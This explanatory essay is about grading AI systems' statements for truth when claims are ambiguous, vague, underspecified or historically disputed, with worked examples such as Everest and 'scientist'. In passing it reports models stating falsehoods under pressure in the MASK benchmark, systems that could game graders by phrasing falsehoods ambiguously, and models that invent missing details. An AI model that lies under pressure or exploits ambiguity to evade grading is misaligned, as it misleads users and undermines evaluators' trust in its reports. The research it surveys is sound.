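# Judging whether an AI system's claims are true when the question has no single correct answer

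## When a question has no single correct answer

To grade an AI system for truth is to take the statements it makes and decide which of them are true and which are false. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose standards under which AI systems would avoid stating falsehoods, and they see three uses for such grades. Developers can train a system on them, certifiers can check it before release, and adjudicators can rule on a complaint about something it has already told a user. For "Paris is the capital of France" the work is trivial. But a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language) might also say any of the following:

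- "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain."
- "Aristotle was a scientist."
- "He is bald", of a man with thinning hair.
- "The bill will pass next year."
- "Minimum wage laws do not reduce employment."

A grader who must mark each of these true or false gets stuck all five times, and for a different reason each time.

The Everest sentence has two readings because "biggest" may mean tallest or largest in volume. Evans and colleagues, who use this example, point out that Everest is the tallest mountain but not the largest in volume. If a claim is what a sentence says about the world on one particular reading, then this sentence makes a true claim on the first reading and a false claim on the second. A sentence or term with two or more distinct meanings is ambiguous. Grading this one requires no further geographical facts and is easy once the speaker explains which meaning she intended.

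Asking the speaker what "scientist" means does not end an argument about whether Aristotle was one. Two historians can agree on everything Aristotle did and still disagree, because one applies the word to anyone who studied nature systematically and the other requires controlled experiments. Each may think the other's definition is wrong, rather than a second ordinary meaning of the word.

"Bald" is the standard example of a vague word. In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) says that Picasso is clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly isn't, but that neither the concept nor the way people use the word sets an exact number of hairs. A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so in borderline cases it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The speaker has less power here than she had in the Everest example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates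 this with "child". A speaker can say she meant a young person rather than somebody's offspring, because the word already has both meanings, but she can't make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending that.

The sentence about the bill is a future contingent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* defines as a statement about a future event that is neither impossible nor inevitable. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a statement is already true or false when someone makes it, though in this case anyone can look up the vote a year later.

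Evans and colleagues cite the minimum wage as a question on which people confidently hold contradictory answers without either side making an obvious error. Many effects of minimum wage laws have already happened, but nobody can rerun a country's economy without the law and compare.

### Unknown and indeterminate

The minimum wage claim may well have a correct answer that nobody knows, which is different from having no correct answer. Suppose a government raised its minimum wage by a stated amount in a stated year. Presumably employment two years later either was or was not lower than it would otherwise have been, whatever economists can prove. Such a question is unsettled, meaning that it may have an answer but the available evidence is not enough to decide it. A statement is indeterminate when it has no settled truth value to discover.

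The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases, using the example of a mother who wonders whether her son is obese. She cannot tell by looking, so she works out his body mass index, which settles many cases but leaves some doubtful. She then tries a weight-for-height chart, but it ignores how much of his weight is muscle. So far he is a borderline case only relative to the methods she has tried, because her question is clear but her methods are incomplete. If no possible method could settle the matter, he is an absolute borderline case, because the question itself is incomplete.

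A grader can use the mother's procedure and ask what further information would settle the question. Better data might settle the minimum wage question, and waiting a year will settle the one about the bill. But even a complete count of his hairs would not settle whether the man with thinning hair is bald. The test has a limit, because some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that "bald" has an exact boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, whether he is bald is also an unknown fact, though they do not expect anyone to find the boundary by counting hairs.

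A chatbot should answer unsettled questions differently from vague ones. On an unsettled question, it can report the evidence and lower its confidence. Lower confidence does little to help when the question is whether a man with thinning hair is bald. It is more useful to describe his hair more exactly, by saying that it is thin on top.

Research on language models does not always distinguish statements that have no truth value from statements whose truth the model doesn't know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts statements into true, false and neither. A statement counts as true only if its probability, given what the model has learned, reaches a set threshold. It counts as "neither" if the model has support for neither the statement nor its negation. That label describes the model's knowledge, so a grader would be mistaken to read it as "has no truth value". It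 would fit an ordinary fact about a small town if that fact never appeared in the training data.

### A minimal account of truth

Evans and colleagues use a minimal account of truth, on which a statement "S" is true if and only if S. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers call this pattern the equivalence schema and associate it with the logician Alfred Tarski. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists hold that nothing significant can be said about truth beyond the instances of this schema. Their opponents accept the instances but add an explanation of why they hold. Correspondence theorists, for example, say that truth consists in matching the facts. A grading standard based only on the schema can therefore be used without settling that dispute.

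The drawback is that the schema leaves each hard question unanswered. "He is bald" is true if and only if he is bald, and the grader still has to decide whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In the Everest instance, the ambiguous word "biggest" appears on both sides. It helps to apply the schema to claims instead of sentences, as some deflationists do with propositions, the contents that sentences express. Then the claim that Everest is the tallest mountain has its own condition for being true, and the claim about volume has another. This also works for Aristotle once somebody has defined "scientist". It does not help with the bald man or determine whether there is already a fact about next year's vote. For the minimum wage, it specifies what would have to be the case but not how to find out.

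One tempting remedy is a third verdict, "neither true nor false". Philosophers call that status a truth-value gap, and it sits badly with the schema. Add the natural companion for falsity, that "S" is false if and only if not-S, and suppose that "S" falls in the gap:

1. "S" is not true, so by the truth schema, not-S.
2. "S" is not false, so by the falsity schema, not-not-S.
3. Together these give not-S and not-not-S, which is a contradiction in classical logic.

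We have to give up either the gaps or the logic. The philosopher JC Beall keeps the gaps and changes the logic, while epistemicists keep the logic and deny that vague sentences fall into gaps. A grader does not have to choose between these views. A grader who declines to mark S as true or false has asserted nothing about S, so the derivation has no premises to start from. It is therefore safe to enter "no verdict" on a score sheet, whereas entering "neither true nor false" would commit the grader to a philosophical thesis.

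### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

What a system states, what it believes, and how the world is may or may not match. Evans and colleagues define a property for each pair.

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that is only honest can still repeat a popular misconception that it believes. Evans and colleagues also apply "truthful" and "undeluded" to systems that are occasionally wrong, because nobody who makes many statements avoids every error, but they reserve "honest" for complete honesty. They also note that a system with no beliefs and nothing to say trivially has all three properties, so developers have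 to aim for informative answers too.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions where the answer was yes or no, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also gave the model a prompt designed to make it state a falsehood. They counted a lie when the model's answer under pressure contradicted its belief, and an inaccuracy when its belief contradicted the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are out of date, but they show why a test of knowledge cannot replace a test of honesty.

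Ren and colleagues left out facts that are subjective or widely debated. Their honesty measure would not strictly need that restriction, since it compares a model's statement with the model's belief rather than with the facts. If a model consistently calls a man bald in neutral conversation and then denies it in an advertisement for a hair tonic, it has contradicted itself on their measure, whether or not "he is bald" has a truth value.

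To check truthfulness, by contrast, the grader compares the statement with the world and can ignore what, if anything, the system believes. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which might come from a calibrated laboratory test or from a language model that produces the figure because such figures are common in texts of that kind. The laboratory result deserves far more trust, but the sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, and the same measurement of the sample would confirm or refute it.

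An old puzzle about assertion also separates the content from the speaker. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, though both halves can be true together. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the absurdity comes from the act of asserting the sentence, because to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. The paper also reports that philosophers still debate whether a language model can assert anything. A grader can check whether it is raining without settling that debate.

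Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for practical reasons. If inspectors tested only for honesty, a developer could build a system so opaque that nobody could identify its beliefs. Worse, training that rewarded both honesty and some convenient falsehood would give the system an incentive to believe the falsehood. They also compare complex AI systems to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what her colleagues know is false. Observers may fairly accuse the company of lying, even though nobody said anything they disbelieved.

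A system's statements about itself are the exception. "I don't know" and "I did not choose that sentence to persuade you" describe the system's own state, so checking them directly requires looking inside the system. Without reliable tools for doing that, a grader has only indirect evidence, such as whether the system's other behaviour fits the statement. Evans and colleagues expect that this evidence will often be insufficient.

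### Missing parameters

"The minimum age for buying alcohol is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. Nobody disputes either law, but the sentence doesn't name a country. Once the user or the chatbot specifies one, the claim is as easy to grade as a claim about a country's capital. If neither does, the fair complaint is that the answer is incomplete.

Test designers know about this problem. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduces the SimpleQA question set, restricts the set to questions with a single, indisputable answer that will not change over time. It excludes "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" because a new season could change the answer, but allows the same question about Season 13. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sets similar conditions for one of its tests, in which a question about the American president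 has to name the year. These rules make answers easier to score, but they also exclude nearly all claims like the five above, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence of how a model handles them.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected questions that a model should not answer outright. In one, a user's dog has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the user asks how much to give her without saying what she weighs. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg, but without the weight a model can only give a formula. They label this "underspecified context" and separate it from "answer unknown", where no further detail would make the question answerable. They created more underspecified questions by deleting the background information that came before the question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. The models they tested, which are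 now old, handled unknown answers fairly well but struggled with the other kinds of question, and those trained for step-by-step reasoning often invented the missing detail.

Supplying a parameter does not always settle whether a claim is true. "Tall" needs a comparison group, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline cases. Specifying the country, the year and the size of the increase makes the minimum wage claim clear, but the evidence may still fail to settle it.

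### The steps of grading

Evans and colleagues recommend that graders separate interpreting a statement from evaluating it. Several evaluators will then judge the same claim, outsiders can see which decision produced the verdict, and developers can automate one stage before the other. They also separate the question of whether a statement is likely to be false from the question of whether an AI system could have recognised that. With the choice of definitions as a step of its own, the work runs in this order:

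1. **Read the claim.** The grader works out what the sentence says in its context, including any place or time that the conversation supplies, and splits up a sentence that makes several claims. "Biggest mountain" needs its reading here.
2. **Fix its terms.** The grader chooses a definition of "scientist", or notes that "bald" has no boundary where this man's hair is concerned.
3. **Compare it with the world.** For the bill this may mean waiting, and for the minimum wage it means weighing evidence that points both ways.
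4. **Allow for what could have been known.** A statement can turn out false although all the information available at the time supported it, and Evans and colleagues would not penalise a system for that.
5. **Report a verdict.** It may be true, false, a score in between or no verdict, and the grader records the reading and the definitions behind it so that someone else can check the result.

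## Claims that can be read in more than one way

Before a grader can mark "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain" true or false, she has to decide what "biggest" means in it. Evans and colleagues suggest that she need not settle on one meaning. She can grade every plausible reading and take an average:

1. List the readings that the sentence allows.
2. Give each reading a weight between 0 and 1, according to how likely a listener is to take the sentence that way. The weights add up to 1.
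3. Give each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1. If the reading is a clear claim, the score can simply be the probability that it is true.
4. Multiply each accuracy score by its weight and add up the results.

For a statement S with n readings, where w stands for a weight and a for an accuracy score:

score(S) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A statement with a low score can count as a negligent falsehood, which means it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of its time could feasibly have recognised this. To check feasibility, Evans and colleagues suggest having a group of benchmark AI systems score statements too. A statement would fail only if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems scored it below a set threshold.

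The weights depend on listeners because the standard exists to protect listeners from deception. Evans and colleagues tentatively suggest asking listeners how likely the system would be, if asked to clarify, to say that it meant a given reading. The average of their probabilities is that reading's weight. A grader could collect these probabilities in a survey.

The test may raise the scores of the systems that listeners trust least. Listeners who distrust a system may expect it to say, when questioned, that it meant whichever reading is true, and this would shift weight onto the true reading. It may be safer to ask listeners what they themselves took the sentence to mean.

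### The Everest example with numbers

Evans and colleagues consider two readings, tallest and largest by volume, but "tallest" is also ambiguous. Everest's summit is the highest above sea level. Mauna Kea in Hawaii, which stands largely under the Pacific, is taller from base to summit, and its neighbour Mauna Loa has a far greater volume. So the sentence is true if it refers to height above sea level (accuracy 1) and false on the other two readings (accuracy 0). The weights below are invented.

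| Audience | Height above sea level (accuracy 1) | Volume (accuracy 0) | Base to summit (accuracy 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Geology students | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Readers of an article about volume | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the same sentence passes for the general public and fails for the other two audiences. Only one reading is true, so the score equals the weight of that reading, however the rest is divided between the volume and base-to-summit readings. The result for the geology students could easily change. If a grader asked a hundred of them which reading they had in mind, the share would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is enough to move their score from 0.45 to above the threshold.

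### Adding up many statements

Grading a whole conversation requires combining the scores of many statements. Evans and colleagues worry that a simple average would do too little to discourage severe falsehoods, because many half-truths could outweigh a clear lie. They suggest measuring how false each claim is by (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a larger exponent a puts more weight on the worst falsehoods.

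In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author described a draft protocol for counting "microlies" that was left out of the published version. The protocol raises falsity to the fourth power, so a chatbot that makes one wholly false statement (falsity 1) scores much worse than one that makes four statements with an accuracy of 0.75 each (falsity 0.25).

| Exponent | One wholly false statement | Four statements of falsity 0.25 |
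|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sum) | 1 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 |
| 4 (microlies draft) | 1 | 4 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.016 |

Suppose one chatbot makes one definitely false statement and another makes four statements that are each 75% true. A plain sum of how false each statement is treats the two chatbots as equally bad. If each statement's falsity is raised to the fourth power before summing, the second chatbot would have to make 256 such statements to match the first. The co-author preferred this because one definite falsehood seems a much more serious violation than four statements that are each 75% true, and called the choice of four a best guess from a few examples. The rule is lenient on a system that is constantly slightly wrong, which could harm its users more than a single glaring error.

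The formula can also assign the same falsity, 0.25, to a claim that has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, a claim that uses a vague word a little loosely (a separate problem, discussed under borderline cases), and a claim that a quarter of the system's listeners will misunderstand.

### Misleading a minority

Suppose an online shop's chatbot writes "The sale ends on 4/5". American customers read this as April 5, which is correct, but British customers read it as May 4. If nine in ten customers are American and the statement is scored by the share of customers who read it correctly, it scores 0.9 and passes, even though it leads British customers to think the sale lasts about a month longer than it does. A seller could choose the date format deliberately to mislead them and still pass.

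Raising falsity to the fourth power makes the problem worse if the grader averages over readings first, which seems the natural way to combine the two proposals. The statement then has a falsity of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, so ten thousand such statements would count as much as one outright falsehood. If the grader instead applies the power to each reading and then averages, the false reading keeps its falsity of 1 and the statement's penalty is 0.1, a thousand times larger.

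An average also doesn't show how opinions are spread. A weight of 0.9 could mean that every customer is 90% sure of the American reading, and so has some reason to check, or that nine in ten are certain of it and the rest are certain of the other reading. Graders could keep the individual answers as well as their mean. Better still, they could set the weights for the particular listener. If the chatbot can see that a customer lives in Leeds, he almost certainly reads "4/5" as 4 May, and the statement scores close to 0.

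This assumes graders can work out what people understood. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, annotators kept interpreting the same claims differently. A patient with ADHD had written that "herbs are proven to be helping with regulating the cycle". Some annotators took "regulating" to mean easing menstrual symptoms, while others took it to mean skipping menstruation. The researchers supplied structured descriptions of the claims to narrow the possible readings, but the annotators still struggled to agree. A weighted average can account for disagreement about how likely each reading is, but it leaves out any reading the grader doesn't think of.

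### Reading one speaker strictly and another loosely

Graders can also choose a reading unfairly, either on purpose or without noticing. In the discussion where the microlies draft appeared, people disagreed about two ratings by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation.

In July 2021 Donald Trump said of the attack on the US Capitol that January: "There were no guns whatsoever." Settles (2021), in *Jan. 6 defendants were armed with guns, other weapons, documents show*, rated this False. PolitiFact had reviewed the case files of about 430 defendants and found several who police said had brought firearms. In October Joe Biden said that health workers vaccinated against COVID-19 "cannot spread it to you". Jacobson (2021), in *Joe Biden overstates how well vaccines prevent person-to-person virus spread*, rated this Half True, citing several studies showing that vaccination reduced transmission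 but did not eliminate it.

A critic pointed out that both sentences, taken literally, allow no exceptions, and that Trump and Biden might both have loosely meant "very few". The critic could see a case for either reading, but it seemed indefensible to hold Trump to the literal one while allowing Biden the loose one.

The co-author who replied would have given Biden a medium penalty and Trump a medium-to-large one, because "whatsoever" stresses that the speaker means it literally. "Absolutely cannot spread it to you" would have been as bad. A sceptic answered that "cannot" is already stronger than a plain denial. Most people could probably say "I will not go to Liverpool this year" truthfully, but not "I cannot go to Liverpool this year". The co-author maintained that a bare "cannot" may be shorthand for something weaker.

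The wording supports the co-author less clearly than this suggests. In the full sentence Jacobson quotes, Biden says patients should have "the certainty" that staff cannot infect them, and that word leaves as little room for exceptions as "whatsoever" does.

Weighting the readings would at least make the disagreement explicit. Suppose, with invented figures, that each claim has an accuracy of 0 taken literally and 0.8 taken loosely. If listeners split evenly between the two readings, both statements score 0.4. If "whatsoever" leads 80% of Trump's listeners to take his claim literally, his score falls to 0.16. The difference in scores then comes entirely from the share of listeners who choose the literal reading, which critics can challenge and researchers can check with a survey. PolitiFact's articles give reasons for each rating but don't state this share.

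In December 2021 Biden said that people should get vaccinated "so you do not spread the disease to anyone else". *Biden says that vaccinated people can't spread COVID-19* (Sherman, 2021) rated this Mostly False, a step down from the October rating, after the omicron variant had begun to spread. Read literally, the October statement was already as false as it could be, so evidence about omicron could not have made it less accurate. That evidence could only count against the looser claim that vaccinated people rarely spread the virus. Either PolitiFact gave the loose reading some weight, or two writers judged similar sentences differently, and the published ratings don't show which.

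One remedy is to decide how strictly to read statements before looking at any of them. *Fact-check?* (2026) does this in its instructions to Perplexity, an AI search service, for judging social media posts. Perplexity gives two verdicts on every post. The first covers only the central claim, and must not be "no" because of loose wording, rounded figures or missing context. The second is stricter and may be "mixed" if the central claim is correct but the framing is misleading, but it must not change the first. However, Perplexity also saw who wrote each post, so it could still have favoured some authors. Graders could prevent this by hiding the author's name wherever the post's meaning does not depend on it.

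### Splitting an answer into single claims

A verdict of "half true" can mean either that a single claim is roughly right or that a sentence makes two claims and one of them is wrong. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) criticises such labels for this ambiguity. According to *Show Me the Work* (2025), some fact-checking organisations, such as Full Fact and Pagella Politica, instead publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can specify which parts of a claim are true.

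Evans and colleagues suggest that the grader split the statement before grading it. "It will rain in New York, and it will not rain in San Francisco" becomes two claims, and the grader checks each in the context of what came before. If a long statement is also ambiguous, she divides it until every piece contains one claim or one ambiguity, and uses weights only for the ambiguous pieces.

Software now does much of this work. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system in which a language model goes through an answer sentence by sentence. The model drops anything that can't be verified, resolves ambiguities where the context allows, and then breaks the sentence into claims, with any inferred context in brackets.

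Splitting a sentence into shorter claims can easily change its meaning. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence says that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. If a splitter extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find that he opposes healthcare regulation and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. They therefore compare the short claim with a version that includes as much context as possible, and look for evidence on each. The missing context matters for grading if it changes the verdict.

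It is also unclear how finely to split a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides naturally into two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson note that one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They conclude that the search for the smallest claims "lacks a clear endpoint", and they leave it out of their criteria.

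Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) found the same problem in practice in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*. An "atomic fact" is supposed to be the smallest factual statement that stands on its own, and many tests of AI accuracy count how many a model gets right. Schmidt and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines for extracting atomic facts from German administrative documents and revised them several times. Agreement still varied widely between two people, between two language models, and between a person and a model. Annotators differed most over how finely to divide sentences containing "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every fact that depends on it. The study shows that careful instructions did not remove disagreement, but it is weak evidence of how common such disagreement is, because only three documents had two human annotators and the models are old.

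Graders who agree on the facts can still score a sentence differently, depending on how many claims they count in it. If a dog was brown but small, "The dog was brown and very tall" scores 0 out of 1 when counted as one claim, 1 out of 2 when counted as two, and 2 out of 3 when the grader also counts "there was a dog". Percentages of correct claims are therefore of little use for comparing systems unless the same person or program split every system's output into claims. Evans and colleagues point out that if graders divide the number of falsehoods by the number of claims, a system can improve its record by adding obvious truths.

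### A separate verdict for ambiguity

A grader can record that a statement is ambiguous without judging whether it is true, instead of averaging over its readings. Claimify labels a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" when a group of readers would probably not agree on the right interpretation. It then discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear.

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried an "ambiguous" label on computer-written summaries, which graders normally mark as faithful or unfaithful to the source document. One summary says that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful if this means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if it means that she spoke after Brexit and after his comments on climate change. Koupaee and colleagues call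 a sentence ambiguous only when its readings lead to opposite verdicts like this, so graders can ignore double meanings that don't affect the verdict.

Professional linguists looked for such cases in 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts settled the final labels. The final count was 131, or about 17%. The label covers more than strict ambiguity. Only 29% of the cases concerned meaning, and even that group included vague wording. The others mostly involved unstated inferences or displaced context. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) has a similarly broad list, which includes a claim that gives a figure as 1000 when the document gives 1001. Many of these cases call for a rule about rounding or inference, since they may have no second reading.

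Language models were poor at finding the ambiguous sentences. Koupaee and colleagues tested Llama 3, a model from 2024, and averaged its accuracy on ambiguous sentences with its accuracy on clear ones, so guessing would score 50%. They first asked the model 41 times whether a summary was faithful and treated an even split as a sign of ambiguity. This method scored 52.0%. Giving the model a list of types of ambiguity raised the score to 59.3%. The best method, which scored 71.4%, had several copies of the model argue for opposite verdicts and then had the model judge whether both sides had sound arguments. When the researchers removed the sentences that humans had marked ambiguous, the models agreed better with human graders on the rest. This suggests that some apparent grading errors were differences of interpretation, although removing hard cases would be expected to improve agreement anyway.

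Many grading schemes have no verdict for claims that can be read in more than one way. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence. Under its rules, the grading model must choose "conflicting evidence" whenever it finds passages on both sides. If one source ranks mountains by height and another by volume, the model could report that the evidence about Everest conflicts, even though the sources agree on every measurement.

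The main drawback of an "ambiguous" verdict is that, if ambiguous statements escape grading, systems have an incentive to mislead by phrasing falsehoods ambiguously. An averaged score is at least lower when many listeners would hear something false. Graders could reduce the problem by publishing the number of ambiguous verdicts beside the number of falsehoods.

### Naming the readings, or asking

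The system can also remove the ambiguity. If a user asks which mountain is biggest and a chatbot writes "Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, but Mauna Kea is taller from base to summit", the grader has two clear claims to check and doesn't need to weight different readings of "biggest". Or the chatbot can ask what the user means by "biggest" before it answers.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list the possible readings of a request, with an answer for each. Given "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should return one database query in which the limit applies to both genres and another in which it applies only to thrillers. For ambiguous requests, the training reward depended on the share of valid answers that the model found. For clear requests, it depended on the share of the model's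 answers that were right, so inventing extra readings lowered the reward. In tests on conversational questions and database queries, the trained model covered more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with. They expected no more than five readings per request, and suggest that a clarifying question may work better when there are more. However, a question requires another turn from the user, while a list takes time to read.

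Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, argues for presenting several labelled readings of a text side by side in law, education and moral debate, where people may mistake one fluent interpretation for the settled meaning. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It applies most clearly where a single answer would hide an unresolved disagreement, such as one recorded in a dissenting legal opinion.

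Models have rarely done either of these things unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, all now old, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of that success came from a tendency to say yes. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and they asked less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful and gives models little reason to reveal doubt.

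A model also cannot name a reading it has not learned. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, illustrate this with the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. The paper distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. Even the strongest model tested fell well short of the full number on average.

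Tang and colleagues estimate what a model knows by asking it several times for every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question to which that answer would be correct, then answers the new question several times. They keep the original answer if the model reliably gives it again. The model can use the results to decide whether to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. If it finds two good answers, it should say so or ask what the user means.

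A model with information about only the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" without any sign of having chosen between readings. A grader cannot fairly call that answer evasive, but can call it negligent if comparable systems of the time would have mentioned both films. The grader can also make this comparison months later, when someone complains about an old answer and it is too late for the system to clarify what the user meant.

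## Historical and disputed definitions: who counts as a scientist

When two historians disagree about whether Aristotle was a scientist, a grader who lists both their definitions has described the dispute but has not decided whether the claim "Aristotle was a scientist" is true. Nobody used the word "scientist" until more than two thousand years after he died.

### Where the word came from

William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, suggested the word "scientist", by analogy with "artist", at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science after the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge objected to the members calling themselves philosophers. Grammarphobia (2012), a blog about English usage, follows the historian Laura Snyder in dating the exchange to 24 June 1833.

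The word "scientist" first appeared in print in March 1834, in Whewell's anonymous review of a book by the science writer Mary Somerville. Nerlich (2016), in *Science communication*, quotes the passage, where Whewell credits the word to "some ingenious gentleman" (himself) and admits that the members did not much like it. He brought it up while complaining that the sciences were drifting apart and had no common name for their students. He did not coin it to describe Somerville, as a popular story claims. Snyder (2011), in *Inventing the Scientist*, accepts both the meeting and the review as part of the word's history. Whewell proposed the word again in 1840, under his own name. Today in Science History reproduces the passage, where he explains that a scientist may be a mathematician, physicist or naturalist, just as an artist may be a musician, painter or poet.

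Good sources give different years for the coining of "scientist". Discover Magazine's *Lightning, the Mind, and a World Before Scientists* dates Whewell's coinage to 1833, while Linda Hall Library's *William Whewell* (2019) dates it to 1834. The first date fits the spoken suggestion and the second fits the printed one, so a grader should accept either unless the sentence specifies speech or print.

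People who studied nature in earlier periods had other names for themselves. Newton was a natural, experimental or mechanical philosopher, according to Linda Hall Library. Galileo taught mathematics, and when he moved to the Medici court in 1610 he asked for the title of philosopher as well as mathematician. Aristotle treated the study of nature as a branch of philosophy.

Most British researchers of Whewell's time preferred "man of science" to his word "scientist", as The Conversation's *How man of science was dumped in favour of scientist* recounts. In 1894 a magazine editor asked eight prominent writers and researchers whether "scientist" was legitimate. Seven replied, and five of them condemned it, including the biologist Thomas Huxley, who compared it to "electrocution". In 1924 the editor of *Nature* let contributors use the word but did not let his own staff use it. It became the normal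 British term only after the Second World War.

Americans had adopted the word "scientist" by the 1870s. They used it for someone devoted to pure research, and used "professional" for someone who applied science for money. Today, by contrast, many people would consider a career in science part of what makes someone a scientist.

### Three definitions and five people

At least three definitions are in use:

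- **Profession:** a scientist has held a paid post for studying or teaching about nature, including mathematics.
- **Experiment:** a scientist investigates nature through planned and repeated experiments.
- **Inquiry:** a scientist investigates nature systematically, by whatever method.

| Person | Profession | Experiment | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle (384–322 BC) | No | No | Yes |
| Ibn al-Haytham (c. 965–c. 1040) | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
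| Galileo (1564–1642) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newton (1642–1727) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shakespeare (1564–1616) | No | No | No |

Aristotle observed animals systematically. He described hundreds of kinds, dissected some of them, and opened hens' eggs at different stages to follow the growth of the chick. As far as we know, he did not make a practice of changing one condition while holding the others fixed, though his study of the eggs might count as an experiment under a broad definition.

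Ibn al-Haytham, who worked in Cairo, changed one condition at a time. He set several lamps in front of an opening into a dark room, where each lamp cast a spot of light on the wall, and covered one lamp to check that only its spot disappeared. Galileo timed balls rolling down a ramp, and Newton passed sunlight through prisms.

Ibn al-Haytham is marked "unclear" because the facts about his employment are unsettled, not because of how "scientist" is defined. Medieval biographers report that he held a post under the caliph and later made his living by copying manuscripts, but they wrote long after his death. A new document might settle whether he had a suitable job.

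The two "yes" entries under profession depend on a loose definition. Shapin (2006), in *The Man of Science*, confirms that Galileo and Newton were professors for part of their careers, but explains that universities employed professors to preserve and pass on inherited knowledge, not to do original research. Newton gave up his professorship to work at the Royal Mint. If a profession has to be a recognised occupation with research among its duties, Newton's entry changes to "no", and perhaps Galileo's does too.

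"Galileo was a scientist" is true under all three listed definitions, "Aristotle was a scientist" is true under one, and "Shakespeare was a scientist" is true under none. "Newton called himself a scientist" is false whichever definition the grader chooses, because the claim is about the word, which did not exist in his lifetime.

There are other possible definitions. The historian Simon Schaffer argues that Whewell's scientist was a trained worker who followed the rules of a discipline and tidied up between the discoveries of geniuses. On that definition, Newton might be too original to count as a scientist. Adrian Wilson (2017), in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, summarises Schaffer's account and gives the chemist Humphry Davy as an example of a genius.

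### Why "the first scientist" is harder

Calling someone the first scientist means claiming both that this person was a scientist and that nobody earlier was. A looser definition of "scientist" makes the first claim easier to satisfy and the second harder. For example, anyone who experiments systematically on nature also inquires into it systematically, so the first systematic inquirer cannot have lived later than the first systematic experimenter.

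"Newton was a scientist" is true on all three definitions in the table, but "Newton was the first scientist" is false on all three, since Galileo met each of them earlier. Ibn al-Haytham is a popular candidate for first scientist, but Aristotle met the inquiry definition about thirteen centuries before him. Ptolemy, who measured the bending of light in water and glass in the second century, may also have met the experiment definition before him. A grader would have to decide whether Ptolemy's measurements were systematic enough, and then whether someone whose writings are lost had experimented systematically before Ibn al-Haytham. That last question doesn't arise in grading "Ibn al-Haytham was a scientist".

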